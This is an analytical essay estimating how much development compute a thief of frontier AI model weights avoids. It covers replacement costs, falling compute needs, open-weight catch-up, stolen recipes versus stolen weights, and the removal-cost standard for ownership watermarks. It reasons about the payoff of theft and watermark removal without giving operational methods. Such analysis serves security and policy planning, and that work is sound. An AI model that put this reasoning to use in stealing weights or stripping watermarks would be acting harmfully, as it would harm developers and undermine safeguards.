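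Anthropic's accounts give limited support to the idea that experiments have surged. Cotra points out that improvements get harder to find, so earlier growth in staff and compute merely kept progress at its old pace. Compute can therefore explain an acceleration only if it has grown faster than before. Anthropic's total compute spending grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and 3.8-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. It grew 4.8-fold from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, but part of that increase came from higher prices.

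Computing for experiments could have grown faster than total computing if Anthropic moved chips to experiments from final runs, and the accounts would not show it. But even if the final-run share had fallen from 30% to 10%, the share left for everything else would have risen only from 70% to 90%, an increase of 29%. To double the computing for experiments relative to the old trend, Anthropic would have needed many more chips or had to take chips from customers.

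## How much development cost a thief of model weights avoids

The development multiple measures a developer's own spending. What stolen weights are worth depends on a different amount, namely what someone else would have to spend to get an equally good model. The thief's saving is

saving = cost of the cheapest lawful route to an equally capable model − what the thief still has to pay.

The thief still has to pay for very little. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two further requirements for using stolen weights: computing for inference, which cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens at the time, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. At RAND's price, $400 million would pay for 80 trillion tokens. A single copy of a model the size of Beam just fits on a server with eight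 H100s, which costs about $140,000 a year at $2 per GPU-hour. A lawful owner of an equally good model also has to pay to run it, so most of this cost doesn't affect the comparison.

The cheapest lawful alternative to theft depends on what the thief wants the model for. Someone who only wants answers can buy them from the developer without paying to develop a model. Stealing the weights would let them escape the developer's restrictions and monitoring, which RAND treats as a serious danger, but would save them no research compute. Theft saves development costs for a company or government that wants its own model and would otherwise have to train one.

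### Three estimates for a $400 million run

Suppose the stolen model's final run cost $400 million, Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4.5. The computing cost a thief avoids depends on how much of the original work a lawful rival would have to repeat.

| What a lawful rival would have to do | Multiple | Computing avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the final run from a known recipe | 1 | $0.4 billion |
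| Repeat the project's own experiments as well | 1.5 to 5.6 | $0.6–2.2 billion |
| Repeat a company-wide search | 4.4 to 10.4 | $1.8–4.2 billion |

The multiple of 1 is a minimum, and few rivals would get that low. Even a rival with a perfect copy of the recipe could hit a bug in its own training software, like the one that probably made Hugging Face restart SmolLM3, so it would need at least some derisking runs.

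The low end of the range for repeating a project's experiments comes from SmolLM3 and the earlier OLMo models, and the high end comes from Olmo 3. These models are all probably far smaller than GPT-4.5, whose project multiple is unknown. For a company-wide search, the low end comes from MiniMax and the high end from OpenAI.

RAND's figures fit the lowest estimate. RAND describes weights as the culmination of computing, data and algorithmic improvements, but it gives only training costs: $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These appear to leave out the experiments done to work out how to train the models.

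### Why $4.2 billion is probably too high

Multiplying GPT-4.5's $400 million by OpenAI's company-wide multiple attributes 83% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 R&D compute spending to that one model. That share would include most of the company's research on video, its experiments for the o-series and its early work on later models. A rival that wanted only an equivalent of GPT-4.5 could skip all of that work.

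Research that several models share is harder to account for. A rival starting from nothing would have to pay for a whole scaling experiment, even if the results served four other models at OpenAI. But the rival would also learn something useful for its own next model. The thief doesn't get that knowledge, so its value should be subtracted from the thief's saving.

A rival that follows a leader can also save money by avoiding approaches already known to fail, but Denain and Wu's comparison of three companies did not determine how much.

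Both adjustments fit into one formula. Let a be the part of the company's search that the stolen model really needed, after deducting whatever is useful again later, and let b be the part of this that a follower would still have to do. Then

computing avoided = F × [1 + (m − 1) × a × b].

If a and b are both one half, OpenAI's multiple falls from 10.4 to 3.35 and the saving falls to $1.3 billion. MiniMax's multiple falls from 4.4 to 1.85 and the saving to $0.7 billion. These values of a and b are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either one. But fairly ordinary discounts are enough to bring the company-wide figures into the range for single projects.

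### How fast the replacement cost falls

These figures also apply only to a rival who trains its model at the same time as the leader. Better methods and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a rival who starts later pays less.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold and a range of 1 to 50. The most relevant rate here is that of catch-up, which is how fast the computing needed to match a level someone has already reached falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates that this requirement falls sixtyfold a year, or halves every two months.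 For each level, it fits a line through the models that successively set records for reaching that level with the least computing, then averages the slopes. However, the average uses subjective weights, and Epoch warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and have sometimes implied absurd rates, as high as 30,000-fold a year.

The table applies four rates to the $400 million run.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
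|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $336 million | $283 million | $200 million |
| 6-fold | $256 million | $163 million | $67 million |
| 10-fold | $225 million | $126 million | $40 million |
| 50-fold | $150 million | $57 million | $8 million |

The cost of the search should also fall if experiments shrink along with the final run. This is less certain, because the rival must first learn the better methods, and some of the most efficient models rely on research that their developers keep secret.

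Smaller developers may also benefit less than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes that help more at larger scales. The first was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In the paper's experiments, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the transformer at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. The second was a better balance between model size and training data. GPT-4.5 presumably had both advantages already, so neither would make it cheaper to match. This favors the slower rates in the table, though the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the paper extrapolates from there.

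Distillation is cheaper still. Epoch AI tentatively suggests a several-fold saving. If that means three to five times, the $400 million run would cost $80–130 million. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill, and it was several orders of magnitude on one mathematics test, MATH. Whether distillation is lawful depends on the teacher model. Some open models have licences that allow it, while training on a closed competitor's outputs may breach that company's terms of use.

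Applying both the full reduction for distillation and the full tenfold yearly fall would count some of the same progress twice. Epoch suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better data, including synthetic data and distillation.

### Open models limit the saving further

A thief avoids no development cost once an open-weights model is as good as the stolen one, because anyone can lawfully download the open model instead. Open models currently take about half a year to catch up with the closed frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar gap of about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

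Other measurements give somewhat shorter gaps. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of capabilities, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two slightly older open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cybersecurity tests like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. It puts the gap at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

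It is unclear whether open models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch's figures suggest they are, but Epoch measured the two gaps at different times. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found the opposite for GLM-5.2. The model's overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber capabilities resembled those of Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

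For someone who can wait, then, stolen weights save about half a year rather than billions of dollars. At the tenfold rate, a rival that began training an equivalent of GPT-4.5 six months late would still pay $126 million for the final run. That would be foolish if a free model of the same quality were about to appear.

The limit is weaker for some thieves. A company that sells access to frontier models can't compete if it is always six months behind. The lags are also measured against closed models that customers can already use, so a thief who took an unreleased model would be further ahead of open models. And the limit lasts only as long as capable developers keep giving their weights away. Epoch noted in April that companies change their policies in both directions, with Alibaba moving towards closed releases and Baidu towards open ones.

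### When the saving could be larger

The discounts so far apply to a rival with enough chips and experienced staff. A company without them may be unable to train the model even if it knows the recipe. GPT-4.5's final run took about 185 million GPU-hours, based on the middle of Epoch's ranges. A company with 10,000 H100s, about as many as MiniMax could rent with its research budget, would need a little over two years for that run. If it also had to repeat experiments as large relative to the final run as Olmo 3's were, it would need almost twelve years in total.

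An inexperienced team would spend more on the search. With Olmo 3's multiple of 5.6, the search costs 4.6 times as much as the final run. A team that needed twice as many experiments to learn the same things would have a multiple of 10.2 and would spend $4.1 billion, almost exactly the figure that looked too high for a competent rival.

A single year's multiple also leaves out what the leader learned in earlier years. If OpenAI's spending on R&D compute tripled every year, its total before 2024 was half of what it spent in 2024, or $2.5 billion. Much of that earlier knowledge is now public, but a developer starting from scratch would have to pay to learn the rest.

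Stealing the weights also saves time, because even a follower who knows exactly what to do needs perhaps three months for a new run. The table of falling costs gives a rough price for starting sooner. At the tenfold rate, a rival that needs the model today pays $400 million for the final run, and one that can start three months later pays $225 million. Starting immediately therefore costs $175 million more, which a thief avoids along with the delay.

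These arguments are right about what a weak actor gains, but that gain is not a saving of $4 billion, because a thief saves only what it would otherwise have paid. A government with 10,000 chips would download an open model rather than take twelve years to copy GPT-4.5, so the theft would give it a better model some months sooner. That may matter a great deal for security, but the leader's research spending is not a measure of its value.

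### Weights compared with training secrets

A copy of the weights gives the thief the finished model and, directly or by inference, its architecture. It doesn't include the mixture of training data, the training code or the record of failed experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. But mid-training experiments for Olmo 3, largely on what data to use, took 2.4 million GPU-hours, and nobody could recover all their results from the final weights.

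A thief who wants a better model next year therefore still has to do research, but the stolen weights help. The thief can use the model's outputs to train other models, and no company can cut off access. The thief can also train the stolen model further, which can cost much less than starting over. DeepSeek built R1 from its own V3 model for about 5% of V3's cost.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast stealing weights with stealing what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building models. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, without further research. An insight can improve every later model, but it doesn't give the thief a model to run. Its value depends on the thief's own computing, data and engineers, though a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. It also depends on how soon the technique becomes obsolete or other developers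 discover it, which might take weeks or years.

They don't put a price on either theft, but the multiple allows a simple comparison. Stolen weights avoid m × F. A stolen recipe avoids only (m − 1) × F on the same model, because the thief still pays for the final run. Suppose a fraction c of the recipe also applies to a second model that costs the same to develop. The recipe then avoids another c × (m − 1) × F, and the two thefts are worth the same when

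c = 1 / (m − 1).

With a multiple of 3, the recipe is worth more than the weights if over half of it carries over to the next model. With Olmo 3's multiple of 5.6, 22% is enough. With SmolLM3's multiple of 1.5, a recipe that carried over completely would have to be used for two further models to match the value of the weights. High multiples are a reason to guard weights more closely, as is often argued, but they are an even better reason to guard the recipe against a thief with plenty of chips.

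### What "as expensive as retraining" means for a watermark

An ownership watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's weights or behaviour that lets the developer show that a suspect model derives from its own. Researchers commonly judge such marks by comparing the cost of removing them with the cost of training a new model. *TTS-Guard* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a related kind of mark for speech models. It doesn't defend against a thief who replaces the part of the model that represents the speaker's voice, because it assumes, without measuring, that the retraining would cost about as much as training from scratch and so remove the economic motive for theft.

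The idea goes back at least to Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They note that anyone with unlimited computing power can escape a watermark by training a new model, so they limit the attacker's time. Under their definition, any method that can produce an accurate model without the mark in a given time must be able to do so in the same time from any starting model, even a useless one, so the stolen weights must give the attacker no head start. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, likewise call a removal method efficient if it takes few resources compared with retraining from scratch. They tested eleven watermarking schemes for image classifiers, and none withstood every attack.

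Both definitions compare the cost of removal with the cost of a training run by someone who already knows how to train the model, which is a multiple of 1. A mark that cost $500 million to remove from the $400 million model would meet this usual standard. It would deter a rival that already knows how to train the model, which needs the weights least, because training its own would cost less. But a rival that would otherwise have to spend $2.2 billion on experiments and a final run could pay the $500 million and still save $1.7 billion.

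Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, come closer to the distinction by assuming limits on what the attacker knows. They prove that removing their watermark ruins the model if the attacker is uncertain enough about what high-quality text looks like. A rival with the recipe could train an unmarked model for $400 million, so no watermark could force it to spend more than that. To deter a rival without the recipe, removing the watermark would have to cost $0.6–2.2 billion if the rival would otherwise have to repeat a project's experiments, or $1.8–4.2 billion if it would have to repeat a company-wide search.

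Current marks for language models probably cost far less to remove than even the lowest of these figures. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested several on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and all of them became harder to detect after further fine-tuning, which normally takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for pretraining. However, the removal cost needed to make a stolen copy a bad bargain falls with time. At the tenfold rate, the $400 million falls to $126 million after six months, and once an open model is equally good, almost any removal cost is enough.
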